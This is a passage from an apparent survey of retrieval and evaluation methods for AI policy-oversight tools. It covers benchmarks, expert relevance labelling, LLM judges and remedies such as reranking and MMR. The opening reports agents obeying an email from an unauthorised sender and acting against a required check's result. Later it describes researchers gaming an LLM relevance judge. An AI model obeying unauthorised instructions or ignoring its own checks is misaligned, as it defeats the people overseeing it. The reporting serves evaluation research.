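These are small models, which developers choose for speed. Larger ones probably depend less on the order of the rules, but they don't follow long policies reliably either. In HANDBOOK.md, agents do office work such as processing insurance cases, with the complete handbook available as a file. Programs check whether the agent took every required action and no prohibited one. The best of 30 model configurations, using Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2 percent of trials. Allowing one failed check per trial roughly doubled the leading scores. Some agents followed an emailed request from a sender who had no authority under the handbook to make it, and others carried out a required check and then acted against its result. Better retrieval wouldn't prevent those errors. Judging someone else's finished action may be easier than doing the work, so the results are only indirect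 evidence of how well models check compliance.

#### A direct comparison

The simulated bank is a rare case where search and whole-policy prompting were tested on the same tasks. Its 698 documents contain about 195,000 tokens, few enough to fit in one prompt for some models. The table shows how often two models completed a task correctly.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
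| Only the needed documents, in the prompt | 33% | 33% |
| Embedding search (Qwen3) | 25% | 13% |
| Documents as files to search with commands | 26% | 16% |
| All 698 documents, in the prompt | About 12% | About 12% |

Putting every document in the prompt guarantees 100 percent recall, but GPT-5.2 did only about half as well this way as it did with search. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally badly either way. Both did much better when given only the needed documents, so irrelevant text lowers performance even when nothing is missing. Even then, they failed two-thirds of the tasks. One difficulty is that the policies interact. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open. The agent has to find both rules and work out which request to handle first.

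Newer models have improved. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 percent of the tasks when it could choose among word search, embeddings and file commands. It used about half as many searches as GPT-5.2 but searched again when the conversation changed, for example to find the procedure for a customer who had become frustrated. Weaker agents searched once at the start and worked from those results. An oversight tool that searches only on the first description of an incident has the same weakness, because a fact that emerges later, such as the involvement of a protected account, can make another clause relevant.

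### Checking every clause separately

A tool can also go through a long policy piece by piece, without relying on similarity or one very long prompt. In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) compared this approach with embedding search in a system that helps a US police department find conflicts between its own policies. The system compares rules with other rules rather than with conduct, but the task still tests whether a search can find a clause that contradicts another.

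The search version takes each of 19,737 passages, finds its nearest neighbors and asks a language model whether the passage conflicts with any of them. In the exhaustive version, an inexpensive model compares every section of one document with a list of all the requirements in another, and a stronger model examines the pairs it flags.

| Method | Conflicts identified |
|---|---|
| Search version's judge, given both passages | 73% |
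| Search version, which has to find the passages | 42% |
| Exhaustive version, given the passages | 88% |
| Exhaustive version, which has to find the passages | 62% |

The embedding search put the conflicting passage in the top ten only 57 percent of the time. For example, narcotics officers never wear a uniform off duty under one rule, but officers must wear one on extra-duty jobs under another. Neither rule was among the other's 20 nearest neighbors. Replacing the embeddings with BM25, adding a reranker, and returning more passages each barely changed overall recall.

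These percentages are rough. The benchmark contains only 26 conflicts, most of them labeled by language models, and the search figure covers just 14. The 42 percent is the search's success rate multiplied by the judge's, so it assumes that how hard a pair is to find is unrelated to how hard it is to judge. All the test pairs shared some terms, so the search might do worse on conflicts without shared terms.

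Searching the whole library took five minutes and cost about $13. Exhaustively comparing one procedure with the whole library would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80, but comparing it with one or two other documents cost less than $2. Exhaustive checking is therefore affordable for a serious incident or a revised policy, but probably not for every message from a chatbot. It also misses some conflicts, since the cheap model dropped six of the 26. Baker and colleagues warn departments that a report that lists no conflicts isn't evidence that none exist.

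The search version has another drawback with repeated use. Editing the documents changes which passages are nearest neighbors, so a conflict can disappear from the report before anyone has confirmed that the edit resolved it.

### Assembling the rule in advance

A company can combine policy clauses beforehand instead of collecting them during each check. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) turned 95 guidelines from a company's internal playbook into logical rules. Each rule comes with yes-or-no questions about a contract, such as whether the contract requires written confirmation of oral disclosures within ten days. A language model answers the questions from retrieved contract clauses, and a program applies the rule to the answers. A search of the playbook can't miss conditions and exceptions that are already part of the rule.

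The test of the system used five non-disclosure agreements, with 475 verdicts verified by the company's legal team. The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations. Every method used GPT-4.1, and the ranges cover four prompt styles.

| What the model received with each guideline | F1 |
|---|---|
| Five contract paragraphs from an embedding search | 37–38% |
| Five paragraphs chosen by a language model | 39–42% |
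| The whole contract | 42–43% |
| Questions from a prepared rule, with retrieved clauses | 74% |

Giving the model the whole contract worked only slightly better than giving it a good selection of paragraphs. With the whole contract, the model found most of the violations but also flagged many compliant clauses, so missing text wasn't its main problem. The prepared rules reduced these false alarms by defining exactly what counts as a violation.

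A newer model closed much of the gap without the prepared rules. On 40 of the guidelines, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65 percent with the original wording, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71 percent with the prepared rules. Malik and colleagues tested only one company's playbook, and the company's documents are confidential, so others can't repeat the experiment. Prepared rules also need maintenance, because a new exception in the playbook doesn't affect the verdicts until someone adds it to the rule.

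## How to measure the gap between similarity and expert relevance

An organization can measure its oversight tool's error rate by having experts label passages from its own collection and comparing their labels with the similarity scores. Collecting the labels is most of the work. It can't take the error rate from studies of medicine, law or AI policy, because the rate depends on the documents, the questions and what counts as relevant.

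### Writing the rule and choosing the queries

Before anyone looks at search results, the team writes down what makes a passage relevant. For TREC's 2025 test, Upadhyay and colleagues split each long query into smaller questions, which GPT-4.1 drafted and people corrected. A passage got a grade of 2 if it answered one of these questions, 3 if it answered two or three, and 4 if it answered more.

Grading a passage by how many questions it answers suits a broad query about sports and society, but in a policy check it would put a decisive exception below an FAQ that answers four minor questions. A better rule for oversight is to list what a correct decision needs, such as the governing clause, the definitions of its terms and any exceptions, all from the version in force. A passage is relevant if it supplies anything on the list. The experts should also record which item it supplies, so that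 the team can later tell whether retrieval missed an exception or only a duplicate.

The test queries should be a random sample of real reviewer searches. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) used queries from recent Bing logs and kept the misspellings, as in "what target stors's policies for shoplifting". People who write test questions with the documents in front of them tend to borrow the documents' wording, which makes the search look better than it is.

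A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If 15 of 50 test queries return nothing relevant, the measured failure rate is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 19 to 44 percent. With 60 failures in 200 queries, the interval is about 24 to 37 percent.

### Labeling without seeing the scores

Two experts then label the same passages independently. The passages should be in random order, without scores, ranks or any sign of which search found them.

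For some queries in the 2024 TREC study, the assessors could see labels that a language model had already given. For each query, the researchers ranked the competing search systems by the assessors' labels and again by the model's. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.72 when the assessors had seen the model's labels and 0.55 when they had not. The two conditions used different queries, which may explain part of the difference, but the assessors probably also shifted their labels toward the model's.

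Experts influence each other too. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalyzed ratings of news summaries by three experts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's scores. A team should therefore calculate agreement before its experts discuss their labels. The experts can then settle on a final label, but the team should keep the originals, because a passage that only one of two experts rejected is weaker evidence of a search error than one that both rejected.

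### Why unreturned passages need labels

Suppose an expert labels only the five passages that the address search returned and finds two of them relevant. Measured recall would be two out of two, or 100 percent. True recall is two out of three, or 67 percent, because the search missed the exception, which ranked sixth and so was never labeled. The same labels would penalize a better search that returned the exception, because benchmarks usually count unlabeled passages as irrelevant.

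TREC reduces this problem by pooling: merging the top results from many search systems and labeling all of those results. In 2024, the top 20 results from 77 sets of submissions gave a pool of about 330 passages per query. A relevant passage that every system missed still has no label, so human judges can measure recall only relative to the pool, as Hagen and colleagues point out.

Pooling also puts later systems at a disadvantage if they work differently from the ones that supplied the pool. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested Rank1, a reranker that writes out its reasoning before judging a passage. On three TREC datasets, assessors had labeled 95 to 99 percent of the passages that older rerankers placed in their top ten, but only 71 to 88 percent of Rank1's. Rank1 also scored lower than the other rerankers. Meng and colleagues think its score is too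 low because many of its unlabeled passages are relevant.

An oversight team can build its pool of passages from an embedding search, BM25 and searches that the experts write themselves. It should then add a random sample of the remaining passages, since all the searches may miss a passage for the same reason. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off saves work, provided the team weights the results. For example, if an expert reads 100 of the 900 passages ranked from 101 to 1,000 and finds two relevant ones, each counts as nine, so the team estimates that the range contains 18 relevant passages.

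### Five measures

The table shows five measures applied to the address search, with k set to five. Three give a share for each query, which the team averages over all its test queries, and the other two count queries.

| Measure | Calculation | Address search |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | Relevant passages in the top k, divided by k | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| Queries with no relevant passage | Share of queries with nothing relevant in the top k | 0 of 1 |
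| Coverage | Needed facts or clauses in the top k, divided by all that the answer needs | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Queries led by a distractor | Share of queries whose best distractor outscores the best relevant passage | 1 of 1 (0.86 against 0.71) |
| Pairwise probability | Share of relevant-irrelevant pairs in which the relevant passage scores higher | 6 of 15, or 0.40 |

Precision shows how much of the returned text is useless to the reader. It can be low even when the search finds every relevant passage, because a query with only three relevant passages can't exceed 60 percent when k is five. Averaging precision across queries can also hide complete failures. If half the queries return four relevant passages out of five and the other half return none, the average is 40 percent, the same as if every query had returned two. Counting the queries that returned no relevant passages distinguishes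 these cases.

Coverage detects gaps that duplicates can hide. Suppose a copy of the processor clause in the staff handbook takes fifth place and pushes the definition of carriers down to sixth. Precision stays at 40 percent, and recall falls to two out of four, or 50 percent. Coverage falls to one out of three because the copy adds nothing the answer needs. For policy checks, the team should also report the share of queries with complete coverage, since one missing exception can reverse a verdict.

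When a distractor outscores every relevant passage, any minimum score low enough to admit a relevant passage also admits the distractor. A reader who looks only at the top result will also be misled.

The pairwise probability measures how well similarity separates relevant from irrelevant passages, whatever the value of k. In the address search, each of the three relevant passages scores higher than the rules on passwords and parking but lower than the three distractors. The relevant passage therefore has the higher score in six of the 15 pairs. With random scores, it would have the higher score in half the pairs on average, so similarity did worse than chance on these eight passages.

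This measure depends heavily on which irrelevant passages the team includes. If the collection also held 100 irrelevant passages that all scored below 0.44, the relevant passages would score higher in 306 of 315 pairs, or 0.97, but the reviewer would still see the same five results. The team should therefore calculate the measure among passages on the query's topic, such as those in the pool. It should also compare only passages for the same query and then average over queries, because a score of 0.8 can mean different things for different queries.

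### Testing for missed items

Lawyers who search large document collections for a lawsuit use an elusion test to check for missed documents. An expert reads a random sample of the documents the search did not return and counts the relevant ones.

Suppose an oversight team searches an AI assistant's conversation transcripts for disclosures of customer data. It finds 40 relevant transcripts and leaves 20,000 unreturned. An expert reads 300 of those at random, and none is relevant. If a share p of the unreturned transcripts is relevant, the chance of this result is about:

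(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If more than about 1 percent of the unreturned transcripts were relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample would be below 5 percent. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent are relevant. For any sample with no relevant items, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

If at most 1 percent of the 20,000 unreturned transcripts are relevant, the search could still have missed as many as 200 disclosures. It found 40, so its recall could be anywhere from about 17 percent (40 of 240) to 100 percent. A sample of 300 is too small to narrow that range.

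If one of the 300 had been relevant, the best estimate would be 67 missed transcripts and a recall of about 37 percent, but the team could be sure only that recall was above about 11 percent. To be sure of at least 80 percent recall, the team would have to rule out more than ten missed transcripts, which would mean reading nearly 4,800 without finding a relevant one. These figures also assume that the expert recognizes every relevant transcript. If the expert overlooks one in five, the limit in the original example rises from 200 missed transcripts to 250.

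A check that takes less work uses cases the team found without the search. If customer complaints have revealed 30 confirmed disclosures and the search returns 18 of those transcripts, its recall for such cases is about 60 percent. Disclosures that customers notice may be easier for the search to find than the rest, so this check complements the random sample but can't replace it.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

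Expert labels are slow to collect, so many teams use an LLM judge. The legal experts who reviewed search results on Canadian case law, for example, needed more than an hour per question.

UMBRELA is a common tool for judging relevance with a language model. *UMBRELA* (2024) presents it as an open-source version of a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing. The tool gives GPT-4o a query and a passage and asks it to grade the passage's relevance on the four-point TREC scale. Meng and colleagues compared its relevant-or-not labels with human assessors' labels on five years of TREC data and report kappas of 0.42 to 0.50. This is about the same as the agreement between human assessors on the 2019 queries.

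Human disagreement is a low standard, though, and LLM judges also tend to overrate relevance. For the 27 queries that assessors labeled without help in 2024, the assessors rated an average of 84 pooled passages per query as highly or perfectly relevant. UMBRELA rated 110 that way, about 31 percent more.

UMBRELA judged some extra passages relevant based on inferences that the assessors didn't accept. For a query about the Roman leader Marius, it gave the top grade to a list of clues that described him without naming him, but the assessor judged the list irrelevant. The assessors made mistakes too. For a query on cancer rates on the "east coast", one gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, and UMBRELA rejected it.

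Smaller models are more lenient. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models labeled 19 to 45 percent of all passages relevant when the assessors had not, and made the opposite error on 2 to 11 percent. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning tended to lower its grade, so how a team splits its documents can affect the labels.

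*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) proposes having people label only the passages on which a model's confidence is low. The raw probabilities that Yu and colleagues measured would be a poor way to choose those passages, because the models' confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right. On the 2019 data, Qwen's average confidence was 0.977 when it correctly labeled a passage relevant and 0.976 when it incorrectly labeled one relevant.

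Yu and colleagues got a better warning by having the models choose the better of two passages, then swapping the order and asking again. The models changed their choice in 24 to 45 percent of pairs. When they kept it, it matched the assessors' preference 85 to 93 percent of the time. A team could send the pairs where the choice changes to an expert.

An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows who the raters were. In Narayanan's test on news summaries, the same model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts' ratings and 0.04 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so their ratings weren't random, but they were apparently rating something different from what the experts rated. The test didn't involve search results, but the same problem would arise if a team checked its judge against general office staff and then used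 it in place of lawyers.

Similar average scores don't establish agreement on individual answers either. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for students. People and GPT-5.4 scored its answers from 0 to 2. On whether the retrieved text supported the answer, the averages were 1.63 and 1.67, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.40. On correctness, kappa was 0.14.

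### Where the judges' errors cluster

LLM judges make more mistakes on some queries than on others. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, embedded each query together with a passage, clustered similar pairs, and compared four models' labels with the TREC assessors' labels in each cluster. They examined the ten queries with the most uneven agreement in each of two datasets. Most of these asked for a definition, concerned a policy, or were ambiguous.

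The models made some errors by reading the query too strictly. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, they rejected passages about Medicare's coverage of CPAP and BiPAP breathing devices. The assessors accepted those passages because they applied Medicare's own use of the term. The models made other errors by matching words too loosely. For a query about axon terminals, which are parts of nerve cells, they accepted passages about "terminal" in finance.

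Both kinds of error are serious for a policy tool because policies give ordinary words special meanings. A judge that applies the everyday meaning of "processor" might mark the definition that makes delivery firms processors as irrelevant. The test results would then not show that the embedding search had missed the definition.

The evidence covers only 20 queries and models from 2024, and it depends on the assessors being right, which Benescu and de Jong dispute for some labels in the 2019 dataset. Still, it suggests that a team can't correct an LLM judge just by subtracting a fixed amount for leniency, since the same judge can be too generous on one query and too strict on another.

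Mohtadi and Demartini used Gwet's AC1 to measure agreement because kappa can drop to near zero when almost every passage has the same label. But AC1 can be high even when two judges don't agree on a single relevant passage. If each judge marks five of 100 passages as relevant and they choose entirely different ones, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is −0.05. Whichever statistic a team uses, it should also report how many passages both judges marked as relevant.

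### When similar models search and judge

A reranker and an LLM judge both read a query with a passage and estimate relevance. If the same model fills both roles, the test is circular because the model approves its own choices.

Meng and colleagues measured this by having each of eight rerankers judge the rankings of all eight. The judges tended to score their own rankings highest, followed by those of rerankers from the same family. Judges from the two older families rated Rank1 much lower, in some cases barely above plain BM25.

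Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated adding UMBRELA as the final reranker to every system in the 2024 TREC test. Twelve systems had a nearly perfect nDCG of more than 0.95 when scored with UMBRELA's own labels, but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Among the five best systems, tau between the human and automatic rankings was −0.40, so the two rankings put seven of the ten pairs of systems in opposite order.

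Reranking with UMBRELA consistently improved the results when measured by human labels. But once the systems used UMBRELA to rerank, its scores could no longer measure how good they were. OpenScholar's reranker learned from Llama 3's relevance scores, so using Llama 3 to evaluate its results would carry a similar risk. Choosing a judge from another model family helps, but Meng and colleagues' results suggest that different families can share preferences.

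### Can LLM judges replace human assessors?

In the 2024 TREC study, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's model-generated labels can replace human labels, at least for ranking search systems. Kendall's tau between the rankings from the two sets of labels was 0.89 by nDCG in the top 20 results and 0.94 in the top 100. Letting the model help the assessors brought no clear improvement over using it alone. The model also labeled passages for all 301 queries, while the assessors completed 27 without its help. Automatic scoring has had similar success in measuring coverage. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites tests in which automatic checks for key facts in answers had a tau of 0.73 to 0.90 with manual scoring.

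Clarke and Dietz reply that such figures are high partly because weak systems are easy to tell apart from strong ones. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51. Developers care most about those systems, since a new method has to beat the best existing ones.

Clarke's team also showed that a system can exploit the automatic judge. They collected results from 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade and compare the passages, and submitted the resulting ranking. It placed fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under human labels. They also argue that only a person with a task can determine whether a passage is useful for it, so an automatic label is always a prediction of that person's judgment.

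The study had human labels for only 27 queries and gave no error bars, so some of the differences among the best systems may be due to chance. It also had no second human assessor for the same queries, so neither side could compare the model with one. The regrading of the 2019 queries later showed that rankings based on different human labels also differ most in how they order the best systems.

The case for replacement is weaker for an oversight team than the tau of 0.89 suggests. That figure is for rankings averaged over many queries, while tau for single queries averaged 0.55. The team also needs to know how often its own tool fails, and a lenient judge underestimates that rate even if it ranks every system correctly.

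A team can still save labor by having a model label everything and experts check random samples of its decisions. Suppose the model labels 300 of 1,000 passages relevant. The experts read 100 of those and accept 70, then read 100 of the 700 rejected passages and find five relevant ones. Applying those rates to all 1,000 passages gives a corrected estimate of 210 plus 35, or 245 relevant passages. Reading the rejected passages is essential. When TREC used UMBRELA to discard passages before assessors saw them, the assessors' workload fell by about 40 percent, but they could not find any relevant passages it had discarded.

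### Scoring passages by their effect on the answer

All the measures so far treat distractors as equally harmless or equally harmful. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, instead score a passage by how much it should help or mislead the language model that reads it. They give the model the question and one passage, tell it to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer, and record the probability that it declines. The passage's utility is:

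u = R × (1 − probability of declining)

R is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for an irrelevant one. A relevant passage that the model readily uses scores close to 1. A distractor that tempts it to answer scores close to −1, and one that it ignores scores close to 0. Their measure for the whole list, called UDCG, is:

UDCG = σ( (sum of positive utilities)/k + γ × (sum of negative utilities)/k )

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ, which is fixed at one third, sets the weight of the harm. For a list with one relevant passage of utility 0.9 and four distractors, UDCG is 0.54 if each distractor has a utility of −0.1 and 0.49 if each has a utility of −0.9. Precision is 20 percent in both cases.

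The difference affects the answers models give. When Trappolini and colleagues surrounded a relevant passage with four strongly misleading distractors instead of four weak ones, the accuracy of six language models fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. The team also selected the best five of 25 passages either by utility or by taking relevant passages first and filling the remaining places by similarity. Selecting by utility raised the share of correct answers by only one or two points but cut wrong answers by about half. With Llama 70B, wrong answers fell from 9.5 to 3.0 percent, largely because the model declined to answer more often.

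UDCG was also better than nDCG at predicting which lists would lead to correct answers. Averaged over the six models and five datasets, its rank correlation with answer quality was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for nDCG.

The measure is harder to apply to oversight. It requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and Trappolini and colleagues tested it only on questions with definite answers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label most of the passages, counting one as relevant only if it contained everything needed to answer the question. By that standard, neither the processor clause nor the definition of carriers would count as relevant in the address search, because answering the question takes both. An expert would need to label them differently, and testing each passage alone would still undervalue them.

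Utility also depends on the reader. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) points out that the same evidence can help one language model more than another, so a team that replaces its model has to measure utility again. The paper also describes an approach that treats retrieval as a way to supply information the model lacks. Under that approach, a passage that confirms something the model learned in training would have little value, even though a human reviewer needs it to verify the answer. Expert labels are therefore still needed when the passages have to serve as evidence.

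If a person makes the final decision, the team can directly measure how the tool affects that person's decisions. Hagen and colleagues recommend tests in which people attempt difficult tasks with a system's help. An oversight team could give reviewers past cases with known outcomes, let half of the reviewers use the tool, and compare how many wrong approvals each group makes.

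## Which changes to retrieval narrow the gap

Once a team knows whether its tool returns distractors, draws on the wrong documents or misses evidence, it can choose a change that addresses that error. Most reported gains are in benchmark scores. Experts have rarely reread the results after a change, so it is often unclear whether they would find the new passages more relevant.

### Removing distractors

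A reranker can move distractors down the list because it reads the query and the passage together, but its effectiveness varies a lot. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Embedding similarity put 75 percent of the needed paragraphs in the top five, and a reranker raised this to 90 percent.

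Reranking gives less consistent results on legal text. In the test on Canadian case law, Zhao and colleagues used a commercial reranker to choose the best results from a list four times as long as they needed. The reranker improved the results at every passage length when the embeddings came from the same company. With Qwen and Gemma embeddings, it helped mainly when the passages were long. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) cites an earlier test on contracts and privacy policies in which a general-purpose reranker lowered recall in the top 64 from 61 to 48 percent. All these figures are based on benchmark labels.

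A filter goes further and deletes the passages it classifies as irrelevant. Kim and colleagues trained one on their medical experts' labels for 3,200 passages, 16 for each of the 200 questions. They compared its decisions with expert labels held out from training, so this is one of the few remedies that researchers have measured directly against expert relevance.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
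| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-4o without training | 70% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on expert labels | 59% | 66% |

About 3.5 of the 16 passages for an average question were relevant. At these rates, the trained filter would keep about four passages, of which 2.3 would be relevant. It would remove most of the distractors but also a third of the relevant passages. GPT-4o would keep fewer than two passages and lose two-thirds of the relevant ones. A policy tool shouldn't lose a third of the relevant clauses, so moving rejected passages down the list would be safer than deleting them.

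#### Filtering combined with query rewriting

A filter can't add evidence that the search missed, so Kim and colleagues combined theirs with query rewriting. A language model drafts an answer, and the system searches with the draft instead of the question. They retrieved 256 passages with each kind of query for questions from the exam collection MedQA. The share classified as relevant rose from 13 percent with the original questions to 32 percent with the drafts, based on the trained filter rather than the experts.

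They then tested the answers on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with k set to 32.

| Dataset | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filter only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
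| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

The combined method's largest gain over no retrieval was 12 points on MedMCQA, but ordinary retrieval alone gained 9.2 points there. MedQA is better evidence for the combined method, which raised accuracy by 6.8 points while ordinary retrieval lowered it by 3.6. On MMLU-Pro, either addition alone made the model slightly less accurate than it was without retrieval.

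GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It gained nothing on the other three datasets, where it already answered 86 to 93 percent of questions correctly without retrieval. These are the best results from six values of k, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

A program scored the answers. The experts didn't read the new passages, so the experiment can't show whether they would now accept more than 22 percent of the passages. A model can also choose the right option without good evidence for it.

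The combined method also helped when Kim and colleagues replaced MedCPT with BM25 or a Qwen embedding model, but changing the search model alone did not consistently help. The combined method requires a draft answer for every question, a filter decision for every passage, and expert labels to train the filter. Rewriting is also risky for oversight because a wrong draft can misdirect the search. If the model drafts "The assistant may not disclose addresses to others", the search for the customer's address will favor the rule about other customers even more strongly.

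### Finding the right document

Reuter and colleagues wanted to keep a search from returning clauses from another company's agreement. They had GPT-4o mini summarize each document in about 150 characters, then added the summary to the start of every passage from that document before embedding. The summary of the Evelozcity agreement gave its type, parties and purpose. With this summary added, part of the clause on independent development became the top result.

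This change roughly halved document-level retrieval mismatch, the share of returned passages that come from the wrong document. The average afterward was 19 percent, which implies about 40 percent before. The earlier figure of over 95 percent covers only non-disclosure agreements, so it isn't the baseline for this average. Passages from the right document could still miss the answer, and on average the results contained only 42 percent of the text that answered the questions.

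Summarizing each document takes only one call to a language model. Two legal experts helped write instructions for more detailed summaries, asking for what distinguishes one agreement from another, such as the definition of confidential information and the exclusions. The experts considered these summaries more informative, but the generic ones gave better search results in most settings.

Reuter and colleagues suggest that the detailed summaries may suit only a narrow range of queries, or that a small embedding model can't fit a dense summary and a passage into one vector. They tested neither explanation. They measured the gains against benchmark labels, and the experts discussed results only for the Evelozcity question.

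#### Splitting documents by section

Splitting documents at section boundaries instead of after a fixed number of characters also preserves context, because it keeps a rule together with its conditions. Singh and colleagues also add each passage's position in the document, such as "GDPR > Chapter II > Article 6", and short summaries of up to three provisions that the section refers to. In the address search, such a summary could add the definition of carriers to the processor clause, but only if the clause explicitly referred to that definition.

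On 776 questions about contracts and privacy policies, a new version of the retrieval method raised the share of the answer text in the top eight passages from 24 to 48 percent. The new version added BM25 to the embedding search and used longer passages. Much of the gain seems to come from returning more text, which also lowered precision from 3.9 to 2.1 percent. The new version's top two passages contained 25 percent of the answer text, about the same as the old version's top eight, at the same precision. The two versions therefore did about equally well when they returned similar amounts of text, though the new one was ahead by a few points at larger amounts.

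The evidence is stronger for statutes. In a test of 3,730 questions about Thai financial law, labeled by other researchers, splitting the text by section raised the share of questions with the right section in the top five results from 59 to 86 percent. However, for 30 percent of the questions, the right section was too long to fit in one of the old method's passages, and the test counted these as failures. On the remaining questions, the old method reached 85 percent.

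The position labels and summaries of related provisions added nothing overall on the Thai questions. They helped by two points when the right section referred to another and hurt by almost two points when it didn't. Better retrieval also barely improved the answers. Singh and colleagues cite results from the test's creators in which splitting by section raised the answer score from 0.722 to 0.739.

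On questions about Indian criminal procedure, recall in the top five rose from 56 to 80 percent. But Singh and colleagues created those questions with AI help and checked the labels themselves. A law graduate independently labeled 100 questions from this and another Indian code, but the paper gives the number of matching labels as "X/100".

#### Filtering by jurisdiction and date

A label is enough to identify some wrong documents. A filter that keeps only the company's own rules would remove the foreign subsidiary's rule from the address search. The exception for protected accounts would then move from sixth place to fifth, and the top five would contain all three relevant passages. The rule about other customers and the delivery FAQ would still rank first and second, because both belong to the company.

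Putting the same information in the text of a passage is less reliable than filtering on it, as the West Virginia bill in the AI policy archive showed. The state's name is only one of many features that affect a similarity score, whereas a filter excludes every passage that doesn't match the state.

Dates are harder to handle. De Martim gives the example of asking whether Brazil's constitution recognized a right to housing in 1999. It didn't, because an amendment added that right in 2000. Successive versions of the article share most of their words, so their embeddings are close together and a search can easily return the current one. A date filter works only if the collection stores each version separately, with the dates it took effect and stopped applying. The date an official system recorded a rule isn't enough, since a rule can take effect later or apply retroactively.

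Filters can also hide relevant text. A date filter drops rules with missing dates, and a filter for Virginia documents excludes federal law that applies there unless the designer allows for it. The case for filters rests more on examples than on measured gains.

### Finding missed evidence

Adding lexical search to embeddings should help when a query contains an exact name or section number. The table shows the recall that Singh and colleagues got in the top five results after splitting the laws by section.

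| Law | Embeddings alone | Embeddings and BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian criminal procedure | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Indian civil procedure | 19.8% | 25.9% |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 90.8% | 86.8% |

Each of the 51 orders in India's civil procedure code has its own numbered rules, so "Rule 1" appears many times and matching both the order and rule numbers exactly helps. But in the GDPR, the explanatory recitals often mention the same articles, and BM25 returned those recitals instead of the articles.

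Other legal tests are no more encouraging. When Reuter and colleagues gave BM25 and the embeddings equal weight, mismatch fell by less than one percentage point, but precision also fell, from 11.0 to 9.5 percent. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the combined search did worse than embeddings alone because BM25 performed poorly on those questions. Since all these results rely on benchmark labels, a team should test whether adding BM25 helps on its own queries.

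Multi-vector retrieval is another option for queries with several conditions, but its advantage depends on the task, and storing a vector for every token takes more space.

#### Retrieving different passages

If a collection contains many copies of the same clause, they can fill the results and leave no room for other evidence. A common remedy, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), chooses passages one at a time and gives a lower score to those that resemble a passage it has already chosen:

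score(p) = λ × sim(q, p) − (1 − λ) × max sim(p, r)

Here q is the query, p is a candidate and r is any passage already chosen. The setting λ runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the formula ranks by similarity to the query alone. Suppose the search has already chosen the processor clause, and the next candidates are an exact copy of that clause and the definition of carriers. The copy's similarity to the query is 0.71 and the definition's is 0.52. If the definition's highest similarity to a chosen passage is 0.4, then with λ at 0.7 the copy scores 0.20 and the definition scores 0.24, so MMR chooses the definition.

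Brouillette and colleagues tested when this helps by adding near-copies to the HotpotQA passages. They measured redundancy as the share of passage pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The table shows the share of needed paragraphs found in the top five, excluding any the initial search missed.

| Near-duplicate pairs | Ordinary ranking | MMR with the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.0% | 78.2% |
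| 0.3% | 71.4% | 73.2% |
| 1.2% | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| 14.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

MMR's setting matters even when there are no near-copies. With λ at 0.3, MMR found only 48 percent of the needed paragraphs in the original collection. The test with added copies was deliberately harsh, since half the copies duplicated paragraphs that the answer needed. When near-copies came from splitting passages into overlapping pieces, as many real systems do, the best MMR setting beat ordinary ranking by only 1.6 points on HotpotQA, but by 12 points on MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four pieces of evidence.

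Brouillette and colleagues therefore recommend diversifying only when the ordinary results contain fewer distinct passages than the question needs. They estimate the number of distinct passages from the similarities among the results. The estimate runs from 1, when all the results are identical, to k, when none are similar. It is about 1.65 for four copies of one passage and one unrelated passage, so the system would diversify if the question needed two pieces of evidence.

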